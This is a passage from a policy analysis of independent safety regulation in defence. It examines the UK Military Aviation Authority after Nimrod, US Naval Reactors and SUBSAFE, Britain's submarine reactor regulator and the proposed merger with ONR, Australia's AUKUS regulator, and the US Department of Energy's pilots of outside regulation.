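| A direct reporting line to the ministry's second most senior civil servant | Abolished that post, so the head reported to the most senior one |
| Ring-fenced money, staff and buildings | Agreed "in principle", but made the MAA use the ordinary budget process |
| Safety cases owned by the regulator | Left them with the operators and project teams, and had the MAA audit them |
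| A joint accident investigation branch, set up by the regulator | Created it in April 2011 |
| Members from the civil aviation regulator and HSE on the board | Gave HSE a place on an advisory committee, but not the civil aviation regulator |

The ministry also named duty holders at three levels: the head of each service, the senior commander of a group of aircraft, and the commander of the unit that flew them. In a presentation, Atherton (2014), of the MAA, described duty holders as having "personal legal responsibility" for safe operation. They could delegate tasks, but not that responsibility. This was a sensible response to the Nimrod safety case, where three organisations had each relied on the others. Engineers in airworthiness posts could also contact the regulator without going through their commanders.

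The service chiefs, rather than the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), kept the final decision on whether an aircraft type could enter service. The defence secretary told Parliament that the chiefs had to keep that decision and that the MAA would provide assurance. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, objected that ministers did not appear to be directly accountable if another aircraft was lost. Leaving the decision with the service fits the principle that the operator has the main responsibility for safety. But it means that the MAA has to step in to stop an aircraft from flying, whereas a licensing regulator can withhold permission.

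The accident investigators were separate from the units they investigated, but not from the regulator, whose head ordered the inquiries. This created a conflict of interest if poor regulation had contributed to an accident. Haddon-Cave wanted inquiries in those cases to report directly to a senior civil servant instead. The ministry promised to write this into the MAA's charter, but the 2012 auditors found that it had not done so, although a similar arrangement was available in practice.

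Aerossurance says Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, but his own figure was 84. In *Nimrod Review* (2009), his statement on the day of the ministry's response, he welcomed its acceptance of 80 of them. Some recommendations have several numbered parts, which may explain the higher count. The number accepted can overstate how much the ministry adopted, because a proposal it accepted "in principle", such as the ring-fenced budget, could lose its most important element.

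### What the outside auditors found

The 2012 auditors considered many of the recommendations complete. People responsible for air safety told the auditors that they understood the MAA's role and recognised its authority. However, the MAA had never been fully staffed. FlightGlobal had reported plans for 250 staff. The team that ran the database of safety reports was too busy with other work to make full use of it, and accident inquiries kept some staff away from their normal jobs for longer than planned.

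A second panel visited in November 2014, with members from HSE, the civil aviation regulator, another government department, and the American and French military. *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)* found that the ministry had carried out the remaining recommendations as intended, and judged the MAA effective and fit for purpose.

Three years later, the MAA External Audit Panel (2017) was more critical, although it still considered the MAA "largely effective". Some interviewees were confused about whether the MAA was there to police or help them. Others worried that units relied on MAA inspectors to catch their mistakes. Military staff stayed for only 15 months to two years, which made it hard to maintain expertise.

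The panel also found that the MAA received about 13,000 safety reports a year, more than its staff could properly analyse. Staff knew about recent safety problems with the Sentry and Tutor aircraft, but the database meant to help them decide where to inspect showed no sign of trouble with either.

These audits are good evidence that the ministry had built a working regulator, and that the people it regulated took it seriously. They are weaker evidence that flying had become safer, because the auditors relied mainly on interviews and documents. The 2017 panel also spent only five days on fieldwork. Its audit was not fully external, because the MAA's director had asked for it and one of the panel's nine members ran another of the ministry's safety regulators.

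### One authority for all of defence

In 2015 the ministry combined its six safety regulators, including the MAA, into the Defence Safety Authority. It covers land, sea, air, explosives, fire and other hazards. The authority writes the ministry's safety regulations, inspects units, investigates accidents and reports each year to the defence secretary. It can order a unit to fix a problem, restrict the unit's activities, or take the matter to ministers.

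The merger gave other parts of defence a more senior regulator, but aviation lost some of what Haddon-Cave had recommended. The air marshal who led the MAA became head of the whole Authority, and an officer one rank lower took charge of aviation regulation. In 2017, everyone the auditors consulted outside the MAA worried that the merger would weaken the focus on air safety.

The Authority's legal basis is also weak. Its powers come from a defence secretary's charter dated 24 March 2015, not from an Act of Parliament. A later defence secretary could narrow the charter without a vote in Parliament. The Authority describes itself as operationally independent, but that independence depends on ministers continuing to respect it.

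### The record in 2025/26

The Defence Safety Authority's report for the year to March 2026 includes figures for enforcement actions, such as orders to stop or improve an activity, and for recommendations from accident inquiries:

| | Enforcement actions | Inquiry recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start of the year | 35 | 467 |
| New | 20 | 51 |
| Closed | 11 | 124 |
| Open at the end of the year | 44 | 394 |

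The backlog of enforcement actions grew by about a quarter. If the ministry kept closing 11 a year, it would need four years to clear the remaining 44, even with no new ones. The Authority says many of the actions involve fuel and gas installations, where repairs take a long time to design, fund and carry out. One notice, to the organisation that runs the Navy's support ships, had been open since 2021.

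Progress on inquiry recommendations looks better, as the backlog fell by about 16%, but closing a recommendation does not guarantee lasting improvement. The Authority says organisations struggle to sustain changes that depend on behaviour, money or continued attention from leaders.

During the year, the MAA became concerned about safety arrangements at some airfields and about how well some RAF units checked their own work. It issued a notice that halted all crewed flying at one unit, and ordered improvements at the level of command above. HSE could not have forced the unit to stop, because its Crown notices are not binding.

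The Authority had less influence over the ministry's leaders. It reported "limited observable collective action" by the Defence Safety Committee in response to its previous annual report. This committee works under the ministry's most senior civil servant, to whom the MAA's head reported in 2012. The Authority also said that it had been reporting poor control of risk, most clearly in land activities, for three years, and that the ministry had failed to address the problem until very recently.

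Some organisations responded much better. The previous report had raised serious concerns about the Navy's submarine flotilla, and the Authority called the Navy's response "first-class". This may be because the Navy could deal with many of the flotilla's problems itself, while staff shortages and old buildings across defence need funding decisions that no single commander can make.

Some of the conditions Haddon-Cave described have also returned. The Authority reported a recruitment freeze, repeated reorganisation, and a shortage of experienced staff in the organisation that buys and supports equipment. It found that people often treated committees and paperwork as proof that they had controlled a risk, much as the Nimrod team had. The ministry is changing its system of duty holders, and the Authority warned that careless changes could make it harder to manage the most serious risks. This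 time, however, the warning is public and came from a body that the ministry had not dismantled.

Air Command, which runs the RAF, was the only one of the four military commands rated "moderate" for safety. The Navy, the Army and the command for cyber and special operations were all rated "limited". These ratings are consistent with the view that the MAA has made a difference, since it is older than the Authority and started with more money and attention. But they do not prove it, because military aviation already had a flight safety inspectorate and formal airworthiness rules before the Nimrod accident.

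### Ajax and the weaker regulation of land vehicles

The Army's Ajax armoured vehicle is a harder test of the same model. Noise and vibration during trials left some soldiers with hearing problems and other symptoms, and the ministry halted the trials. A review published in December 2021 by David King, the ministry's director of health and safety, found that people had raised concerns for years before the ministry acted on them. In November 2025, about 30 soldiers became ill after an exercise in the vehicles, and the ministry paused their use again.

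King worked in the ministry's head office, not for the Authority's land regulator, so his review does not show that the land regulator was effective. An assessment of that regulator should establish when it first learned about the vibration, whether it had the power to stop the trials, and why it did or did not use that power. A regulator that steps in only after soldiers report symptoms has acted too late to prevent their injuries.

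The Authority's latest report suggests that checks on land equipment are still much less developed than those on aircraft, even though the land regulator was moved into the same organisation as the MAA. The Authority rated the Army's certification work "unsatisfactory", its lowest grade, because money and staff were short and procedures were immature. The command for cyber and special operations had also been slow to decide which equipment needed a certificate.

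### Can an in-house regulator be independent?

A campaigner who had worked for the ministry argues in *The Elephant in the room and the case for independence* that the MAA could not recruit suitable people from inside. All MoD staff already had a duty to report airworthiness failings, so in the campaigner's view anyone who joined the regulator had either failed in that duty or lacked the experience to notice the failings.

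This argument leaves out people who reported problems and were ignored. The same campaigner claims in *The Military Aviation Authority* that these included civilian specialists, but that the MAA employed very few of them and relied mainly on RAF staff and consultants. If so, the ministry made a recruitment mistake that it could correct without moving the regulator out of the ministry. An external regulator might also have to recruit from the organisation it regulates, as Britain's nuclear inspectorate did after Windscale.

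Military career paths are a more serious problem. An officer who will return to the RAF after two years at the regulator may hesitate to ground an aircraft that a future commander wants to fly. There is no direct evidence that this has changed a decision, but such an effect would be hard to detect because an inspector who decides not to issue a notice may leave no record. Longer postings and more civilian inspectors would reduce both this pressure and the loss of expertise that worried the 2017 auditors.

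The ministry also controls the regulator's budget and the money for repairs, which helps explain why the Authority can stop flying at one unit but cannot get old fuel installations replaced. An external regulator could not make the Treasury pay for a new installation either, but its power to close an old one would not depend on a charter that the operator's minister can change.

The main argument for an in-house regulator is that military safety requires specialist knowledge and access to secret work. The inquest into the Nimrod deaths partly supports this view. The coroner called for the whole fleet to stay on the ground until the ministry had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Defense Industry Daily reported in *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* that the ministry did not have to comply and kept the aircraft flying, having already stopped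 refuelling them in the air and using their hottest air systems in flight. Haddon-Cave, who was himself critical of the ministry, later concluded that the coroner had misunderstood the legal test.

But a coroner is not a specialist regulator, and the ministry employed many specialists before 2006 without preventing the accident. The reforms gave some of them jobs outside the delivery organisation and the authority to say no. This improved on the arrangements in place when XV230 was lost, and the regulator still uses its power, as its order to stop flying in 2025/26 shows. The main weakness is that senior ministry officials can receive a critical report and do little about it. Without taking inspectors away from the aircraft, Parliament could put the Authority's powers in statute and require the Defence Safety Committee to respond publicly to each annual report by a fixed date.

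## Choosing who regulates naval reactors

The Convention on Nuclear Safety does not cover submarine reactors, so each country has had to choose its own way of regulating them. In Britain, a nuclear regulator within the Defence Safety Authority oversees the submarine reactors, and neither body has a statutory basis. The United States and Australia have both legislated on naval reactor safety. Congress protected an organisation that regulates itself, while Australia's Parliament created a separate regulator with the power to license.

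### How the US Naval Reactors office works

Admiral Hyman Rickover took charge of the US naval reactor programme in 1949 and led it for more than 30 years. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he was the customer for the reactors and also the official responsible for their safety. His organisation, Naval Reactors, now belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy (DOE).

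The legal basis for regulating U.S. naval reactors is Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed in February 1982 as Admiral Hyman Rickover retired. The order puts one director in charge of research, design, construction, testing, operating procedures, maintenance and disposal. The same director sets and enforces the safety standards that protect crews, workers and the public. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would remain in force until a law changed it, so a president can't revoke it alone.

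The director is appointed for eight years, and a naval officer in the post is a full admiral. The Navy and Energy secretaries can end the term early, but only if both agree. A director can also leave early, as one did after less than three years to become head of the Navy. William Houston, who took over in January 2024, is only the eighth person to run the programme.

Fleet commanders decide where the ships go, but Naval Reactors controls how crews run the reactors. Its engineers approve each design and any later change. Its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report to headquarters, not to the local manager. The director interviews officers before they can join the programme, and examiners regularly test each ship's crew on drills and written procedures.

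### The case for self-regulation

Naval Reactors is the strongest example in favor of leaving safety with whoever is responsible for the mission. Engineers who approve a design must deal with its faults for the 30 years or more the ship is in service, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. The director is senior enough to argue with fleet commanders and stays in the post long enough to see the results of a decision. Safety orders also don't have to pass from one agency to another, so the disputes that Wilson and Rachal described do not arise.

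Naval Reactors also has a strong practical reason to avoid accidents. American nuclear ships have visited more than 50 countries, and a serious reactor accident could close many of those countries' ports to the whole fleet.

The naval reactors programme also accepts some outside scrutiny. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews its new reactor designs but cannot veto them. In 1991 GAO examined the programme's laboratories and test sites and found no significant deficiencies, at a time when GAO was very critical of other DOE sites.

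In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the naval reactor programme for cheating on qualification exams at a training reactor in South Carolina. Investigators found that the cheating had gone on for about seven years. The Navy discovered and punished the cheating itself, but seven years is a long time for an organisation that relies so heavily on testing its operators.

### What 7,000 reactor-years can prove

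Naval Reactors has accumulated more than 7,000 *reactor-years* (the years each reactor has operated, added together) without a reactor accident. This is an excellent record, but serious accidents are so rare that even 7,000 reactor-years leave a lot of uncertainty about how likely one is.

Suppose each reactor has the same chance, p, of a serious accident every year. The chance of no accidents in 7,000 reactor-years is then about e^(−7,000p). That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/7,000, or one accident in 2,300 reactor-years. The record is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower than that, but it can't show how much lower.

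Civil nuclear power stations, most of them under separate regulators, have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 17% chance of matching the naval record of 7,000 reactor-years without losing a reactor, or 35% if Fukushima counts as one accident instead of three. So the naval record alone does not prove that self-regulation is safer than civil regulation. The comparison is also rough, because naval reactors are much smaller but must handle rapid changes in power and possible battle damage.

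Like the American navy, the Soviet navy had a large nuclear fleet and no regulator outside the state's defence establishment. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 exposed the crew to so much radiation that eight men died within weeks. In August 1985 a reactor on another submarine exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten people. The government kept both accidents secret. Both navies regulated themselves, so the American safety record must depend on something else, such as Naval Reactors' technical staff, its funding or its director's authority.

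### SUBSAFE and the loss of USS Thresher

The US Navy applies a different form of self-regulation to the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The water probably damaged electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor and leaving the submarine without enough power to drive itself to the surface. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture in the compressed air most likely froze and blocked the pipes.

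During the submarine's last period in dock, the shipyard tested 145 of the roughly 3,000 such joints on Thresher with ultrasound and found that 14% were below standard. It did not test the rest before the submarine went back to sea.

The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme within months. It covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the systems that help it recover from flooding. The Navy must certify that these parts and systems meet the requirements before a submarine can dive without special restrictions. Certification depends on *objective quality evidence*, which means measurements, test results and other records that somebody else can verify, rather than on an engineer's opinion.

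SUBSAFE also divides authority among three groups. The programme manager controls cost and schedule, a technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a safety office audits the evidence. The manager can choose between acceptable designs but cannot accept an unsafe one to save time. The Nimrod project team, by contrast, had to both deliver savings and judge its own safety case.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines in accidents. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, and it has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. Losses had already slowed before 1963, since the Navy lost only three submarines, including Thresher, in the 18 years after the Second World War. But at that rate it would have lost about ten more since 1963, so the record is fairly strong evidence that SUBSAFE, together with better submarine design, made a difference.

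The main weakness of a system based on records is that somebody can falsify them. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 until 2017, when a colleague noticed altered records. More than 240 batches of steel were affected. An auditor who only checks that every test has a certificate would have missed the faked results, so a different laboratory needs to test some samples.

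### Can another government copy Naval Reactors?

The Department of Energy's record is the best evidence that Naval Reactors is hard to copy. The department and its predecessors had similar powers to regulate themselves at Fernald, Hanford and Rocky Flats, and they left severe contamination there. Naval Reactors belonged to the same department and did much better. A law that allows self-regulation is therefore not enough to make it work.

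Naval Reactors has a narrow job, with one basic type of reactor and one main customer. It trains its operators itself and can reject those it doesn't want. Rickover led it for its first three decades and had enough support in Congress to survive disputes with his superiors. A new organisation could copy the director's eight-year term immediately, but it would need many years to build comparable expertise.

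Parts of the model are easier to copy. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA study both Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. NASA then gave engineers outside its project teams authority over technical requirements. It flew 22 more shuttle missions without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the change worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe missions was already about two-thirds.

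Anyone proposing a similar arrangement should be able to name an occasion when the safety organisation delayed something operational commanders urgently wanted. If they can't, the proposal probably copies Naval Reactors' exemption from outside regulation without the internal authority that justified it.

### Britain's rule that outcomes be "at least as good"

Britain's nuclear licensing law does not apply to reactors in ships or other vehicles, so a submarine reactor needs no licence. The Ministry of Defence (MoD) has other exemptions for reactors and nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) explains that the defence sector can depart from the law when it cannot fully comply and has an overriding defence reason to keep operating. The prime minister commissioned the taskforce that produced the review, and the economist John Fingleton led it.

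Where the MoD is exempt from a law, the defence secretary's policy still requires arrangements that produce outcomes "at least as good" as those the law requires. According to Fingleton, this applies "so far as reasonably practicable", which lets the MoD weigh the benefit of a safety measure against its cost. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment DNSR Quarterly Report*, which covers April to June 2025, has "so far as is practicable". In British safety law this is usually a stricter test, because it depends on what is feasible and gives less weight to cost. The regulator's web page leaves out the qualification. An assessor should therefore ask to see the policy and any written justification for a departure from the law.

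The rule is also hard to test by results, because reactor accidents are so rare that the MoD could have much weaker protection than a civil operator for decades without an accident. Someone has to compare the precautions instead, and for submarine reactors that is mainly the job of the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), which is part of the ministry.

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) uses authorisation instead of licensing. A civil site needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the external regulator, and must meet 36 standard conditions on matters such as training, maintenance and emergency plans. DNSR's authorisation conditions closely follow these and add others for military work, including the transport of defence nuclear material. DNSR says it departs from ONR's approach only where necessary.

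ONR can prosecute a licence holder or direct it to shut down an operation. DNSR has no direct legal powers, as Fingleton points out. It can still take enforcement action, and officers have good career reasons to obey. But its authority comes from MoD policy, so its last step in a dispute is to take the matter to senior officials in the ministry, which makes the final decision.

### Who regulates a submarine in dry dock

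Responsibility becomes more complicated when a submarine enters a dockyard, because ONR and DNSR may both have an interest in the same job. Devonport Royal Dockyard Limited, a private company owned by Babcock, maintains the Navy's nuclear submarines at Devonport in south-west England. The company holds the nuclear site licence, so it has to answer to ONR, while DNSR regulates the submarine's reactor, including during maintenance. A dockside crane, for example, is part of the licensed site, but if it dropped a heavy load it could damage a reactor that DNSR oversees.

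The two regulators manage the boundary through a memorandum between ONR and the MoD and a more detailed letter between ONR and DNSR. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2026) said in response to a freedom of information request that these documents cover the licence conditions as a group. It held no information specifying the boundary for the condition on staff competence.

In the previous two years, ONR had carried out four inspections at Devonport that included the training or competence of the licence holder's staff, all of which concentrated on people who worked with dockside cranes. It had not inspected the competence records of any contractor that supplied plant or equipment to the site, although it had the power to do so. The contractors may still have been competent, and someone else may have checked their records. But such a gap can develop when two regulators share a site, because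 each may assume that the other, or the site operator, has checked.

Regulation of the nuclear weapons factories is divided in a similar way. ONR regulates work at the Atomic Weapons Establishment's sites, while DNSR regulates the design of the warheads, according to the Institute for Government.

### The fuel fault at Vulcan

The Vulcan test site, on the north coast of Scotland, had a reactor of the same type as those in Britain's Trident missile submarines. Rolls-Royce ran it for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry had the reactor's fuel used for longer and harder than the fuel at sea, so that any problems would appear on land first.

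In January 2012, instruments detected a small amount of radioactivity in the water that cooled the core. The most likely source was a microscopic hole in the metal around the fuel. The operators shut the reactor down, investigated, and restarted it that November. The radioactivity stayed within the cooling circuit, and the ministry rated the event zero on the international scale for nuclear incidents, meaning it had no safety significance.

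DNSR knew about the fault, but the Scottish Environment Protection Agency, an external regulator, learned of it only in September 2012. The MoD asked the agency to restrict the information for security reasons. The public heard in March 2014, when the defence secretary, Philip Hammond, announced that the Navy would refuel the submarine HMS Vanguard as a precaution, at a cost of about £120 million. Scotland's first minister, Alex Salmond, complained that nobody had told his government.

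The test reactor had served its purpose by revealing a possible problem before it appeared in a submarine. There is no evidence that the fault harmed anyone or that DNSR handled it badly. But for two years, only a small group could judge whether it had caused harm or been handled badly. The defence secretary was responsible for the reactor, the regulator and the decision on when to tell Parliament, much as Macmillan had been after the Windscale fire. If the fault justified spending £120 million, it was probably important enough to report to Scottish ministers in 2012.

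The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) now sends quarterly reports on Vulcan to a local stakeholder group. One report lists three visits between April and June 2025 and no enforcement action. One visit was for an "extraordinary" meeting of the site's safety committee, and another was for a three-day emergency exercise. The report doesn't include the reason for the meeting, the result of the exercise, or what the inspectors found.

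### Australia's statutory regulator

Australia plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and later build its own with Britain, under the AUKUS defence agreement. It had no naval reactors, so it could design a regulator before the submarines arrived. Parliament passed the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act in October 2024, and the new regulator began work in late 2025.

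The Act requires licences for nuclear work on the submarines and at designated sites in Western Australia and South Australia. It gives inspectors legal powers and creates penalties for breaches. An Australian defence minister would need Parliament to change the law to remove these powers, whereas a British one could amend the Defence Safety Authority's charter. Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator has a formal arrangement to cooperate with the Australian regulator.

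The most controversial question was which minister the regulator should answer to. The government chose the defence minister, who also oversees the Navy and the agency acquiring the submarines. Critics, including the Greens senator David Shoebridge, argued that a regulator in the defence portfolio could not be properly independent. Australia already had an alternative in its civil regulator, the Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency, which belongs to the health portfolio and licenses a research reactor that the government owns.

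The government replied that the regulator would be separate from the Navy and the Department of Defence, and that the minister could direct it only in limited circumstances involving national security. A specialist body in the defence portfolio would also find it easier to protect American and British reactor secrets. Secrecy justifies vetting inspectors, but an official in the health portfolio can hold the same security clearance, so it is not a reason to make inspectors answer to the defence minister.

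The choice of minister matters most when the regulator wants to keep a submarine in port. The statute makes it harder to overrule the regulator openly, but a minister could still pressure it through funding and appointments. Australia does not yet have its own nuclear submarine, so nobody knows how the regulator would respond.

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Naval Reactors | DNSR | Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator |
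| Type | Self-regulation | In-house regulator | Statutory regulator in the defence portfolio |
| Source of authority | Executive order that Congress made permanent | MoD policy | Act of Parliament |
| Designs the reactors? | Yes | No | No |
| Main control | Direct approval of designs, procedures and operators | Authorisation | Licence |
| Answers to | Navy and Energy secretaries | Defence secretary, through the Defence Safety Authority | Defence minister |

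### The proposal to merge Britain's two nuclear regulators

In November 2025, the Fingleton review recommended merging DNSR into ONR. The review focused mainly on cost and delay. It found that some defence projects had as many as six regulators with nobody clearly in charge, and that operators of shared sites had to satisfy two nuclear regimes, often for the same equipment.

The merger would also help with staffing, because DNSR would gain access to ONR's specialists in subjects such as earthquake engineering, reactor physics and digital controls, and might need fewer consultants. This is a serious advantage, as the Defence Safety Authority described the shortage of qualified and experienced people as the most significant and persistent obstacle to improving safety across defence. ONR had more than 600 staff, although many would need security clearance before they could help.

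A separate defence unit, which the review calls an "enclave", would do the secret work inside ONR. The review wanted this unit to keep most of DNSR's present functions and freedoms:

- It would continue to regulate submarine reactors by authorisation, during commissioning, at sea and in maintenance, "without interference from civil statutory regulation".
- It would still take account of the MoD's other regulators, such as those for explosives and fire.
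- It would keep information critical to allies' defence away from civil regulators, and MoD procedures would still govern the release of MoD information.
- It could have its own regulatory policy where the defence secretary required one.
- It could still apply exemptions from the law to support defence aims.

Under these terms, inspectors would change employer but would not necessarily gain any more power over a submarine reactor. They would be more independent because they would no longer rely on the MoD for promotion. However, the defence secretary would still have a large say in the rules, and another fault like the one at Vulcan could stay secret for just as long. The review also proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to settle major disputes between regulators, but it would have no authority over decisions on operating naval reactors.

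The review did not recommend a department to oversee ONR, which is currently under the Department for Work and Pensions. Some people had told the taskforce that this arrangement weakened accountability because the department had no other interest in nuclear policy. Others feared that ONR would lose independence under a department that promotes nuclear technology. The second concern is more serious for a merged regulator, for the same reasons as in Australia. A department that is not responsible for delivering submarines has less reason to object when an inspector delays one.

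Another recommendation concerned DNSR's place in the MoD's "three lines of defence", a common model of managing risk. The people doing the work form the first line, specialists who oversee them form the second, and independent internal assurance forms the third. The review found that DNSR had taken on a third-line role and so was helping to run the system it regulated. The review said government guidance required a regulator to be outside all three lines. The government agreed, but the Defence Safety Authority, DNSR's parent body, still described its own work as third-line assurance in its report for the year to March 2026.

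### Progress since the government accepted the merger

In *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, the UK government accepted the merger on condition that it protected national security and international commitments. These commitments matter because Britain's naval reactor programme has relied on American technology since the 1950s. The government also planned to give ONR a new objective covering growth and security, which raises a separate question about its independence.

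The review had set a target of March 2026 for this recommendation. The government instead promised final plans and the first changes by autumn 2026, and a complete merger by the end of 2028. In the same document, the prime minister set a general deadline for the reforms of the end of 2027, a year before the merger is due to be complete.

Cooperation between the regulators has moved faster than the merger. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* reported that ONR had brought the heads of the relevant regulators together under a "lead regulator" arrangement, with DNSR as a partner. ONR coordinates the group's work on large projects, but this does not give it DNSR's responsibilities. In UK Parliament's *Office for Nuclear Regulation*, a minister said that the group had agreed its terms of reference and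 projects, and that progress was being reviewed at monthly meetings.

The merger will probably need new legislation. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), an analysis by a group of barristers, predicts that Parliament will have to amend the Energy Act 2013, which created ONR, and possibly the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May 2026 but gave little detail. When asked whether the government would introduce the Bill before the summer recess, the energy minister, Michael Shanks, said only that it would do so "when Parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026).

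Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, cautiously supported the idea in June. In S&P Global's *‘Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026), he recognised its "potential benefits" and said it could reduce the burden on defence operators without lowering safety standards. In September, ONR's article in Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), still described the merger as a government commitment. That month, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*).

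The most important detail for the Bill to settle is whether inspectors in the defence unit will have powers under an Act of Parliament or continue to rely on MoD policy. If they rely on policy, they will work for an external regulator but still have to ask the ministry to enforce their decisions on submarine reactors.

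## Moving to an outside regulator: the attempts at the US Department of Energy

Britain's plan to merge its nuclear regulators has a failed American precedent. In December 1996, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the Department of Energy (DOE) would ask Congress to transfer regulation of its nuclear sites, including the weapons plants, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over about ten years. DOE and its predecessors had regulated their own nuclear safety since 1946. O'Leary's successors dropped the plan, and since 2025 DOE has extended its authority to reactors that private companies build.

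### An advisory board for the weapons plants

By the late 1980s, Congress knew that weapons production had left dangerous contamination and that ageing plants needed work to meet modern standards. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted an outside body to advise the Energy Secretary, but wanted the Secretary to keep the final decision for reasons of national security. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five members and its own technical staff. It covers the weapons programme's plants, laboratories and waste stores, but not naval reactors.

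In a report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) described how its recommendations work:

1. The Board reviews a design, an operation or an incident. It can inspect sites, issue subpoenas and hold public hearings.
2. If it believes that the public or workers need more protection, it sends a recommendation to the Energy Secretary. It has to consider whether the measure is technically and economically feasible.
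3. The secretary must respond, and can accept or reject all or part of the recommendation.
4. If the secretary accepts, DOE writes a plan to carry it out. If the budget makes this impracticable, the secretary has to tell the president and Congress.
5. If the danger is severe or imminent, the Board also sends its recommendation to the president and the Defense Secretary.

The Board cannot set binding standards, license a plant, order it to stop or fine anyone. It reviews the design of each new facility before construction, but DOE can legally build over its objections. It also depends on DOE for information and on the president to fill its seats.

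By November 1998, the Board had made 174 specific recommendations, and no secretary had rejected any of them. One led DOE to bring its safety standards closer to the NRC's. Another led to DOE's first department-wide system for checking the qualifications of staff in critical safety jobs. A third led to written agreements with contractors on the conditions for hazardous work, much like those of a licence.

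This is a good record for a body that cost less than $15 million a year. However, DOE was still working on some of the recommendations it had accepted, and a secretary can avoid a dispute by accepting a recommendation and then taking years to carry it out.

### From a promise to a ten-year plan

O'Leary's first promise, in 1993, covered only worker safety, which she wanted the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate. In 1994, four members of the House proposed a bill under which the NRC would license all new DOE weapons and research facilities and a commission would consider the existing ones. At a hearing, the former NRC chairman John Ahearne supported outside regulation and the Board's chairman, John Conway, opposed it. DOE asked for time to study the idea. The bill never left committee.

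In January 1995, O'Leary appointed an advisory committee chaired by Ahearne and a former head of OSHA. It held eight two-day public meetings, according to Stephens and Coleman's *Toward External Regulation of the Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*. That December, the committee concluded that widespread contamination and the huge cost of cleanup were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed", as GAO reported. The committee also found that DOE had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny.

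The committee wanted OSHA to regulate most worker safety, and either the NRC or a strengthened Board to regulate plant safety. DOE would keep control of nuclear explosive safety and, at least at first, security.

Contamination was strong evidence that DOE had managed its sites badly, but by 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency and the states already regulated most of it. The proposed regulators would mainly deal with accidents and injuries, and contamination was weaker evidence about those. The Board cited a study by the National Academy of Public Administration that found DOE's injury and illness statistics had always compared favourably with private industry's. But the managers responsible for the contamination had also been responsible for the plants, so the committee had good reason to distrust their safety decisions too.

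A working group of 22 federal employees, mostly from DOE, then narrowed the ways of making the change to two. The NRC and the Board could share the work permanently, at a cost to both of $50 million to $60 million a year, or the NRC could take over completely, at $150 million to $200 million a year. O'Leary chose the second. Research facilities would move to the NRC within five years, cleanup sites within ten, and weapons facilities last, when the Board would merge into the NRC.

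DOE never sent Congress the bill needed for outside regulation. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to test outside regulation first, an approach a DOE official described as "more business-like". In *Successful Transition of DOE to a Regulated Environment* (1998), Reynolds, Curtiss and Echols still thought some form of NRC regulation "virtually inevitable".

### How the pilots worked

Peña and the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, agreed in November 1997 to try *simulated regulation* at six to ten facilities over two years (Moler, 1998). NRC inspectors would compare each facility with the standards they considered appropriate and report any significant danger to DOE, but they could not enforce anything. The two agencies would then write a joint report on whether Congress should give the NRC real authority.

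They completed only three pilots. The findings and costs in this table come from GAO's Gary Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*:

| Facility | NRC's conclusion | DOE's estimate of the cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, California | Could license it immediately | $170,000, plus up to $75 million to dismantle two old accelerators |
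| Radiochemical Engineering Development Center, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Could license it immediately | Included about $4 million for radiation alarms |
| Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuel, Savannah River, South Carolina | Some changes needed first, but none urgent | $5.3 million to $12.8 million |

OSHA also inspected Berkeley and Oak Ridge and calculated the fines that a private employer would have faced. At Oak Ridge it found 75 violations and rated 54 of them serious, and the fines would have been $75,000. Two hazards needed immediate correction. The fines at Berkeley would have been $58,000. OSHA officials said the results were similar to those at commercial sites of the same size.

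The pilots omitted the most difficult sites. None of the three pilot sites had a nuclear reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, although defence and cleanup programmes funded 80% of DOE's nuclear facilities. GAO found that the agencies had chosen sites partly because the contractors were willing to take part. Berkeley's managers volunteered because they were very confident of a good result.

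### Two readings of the same results

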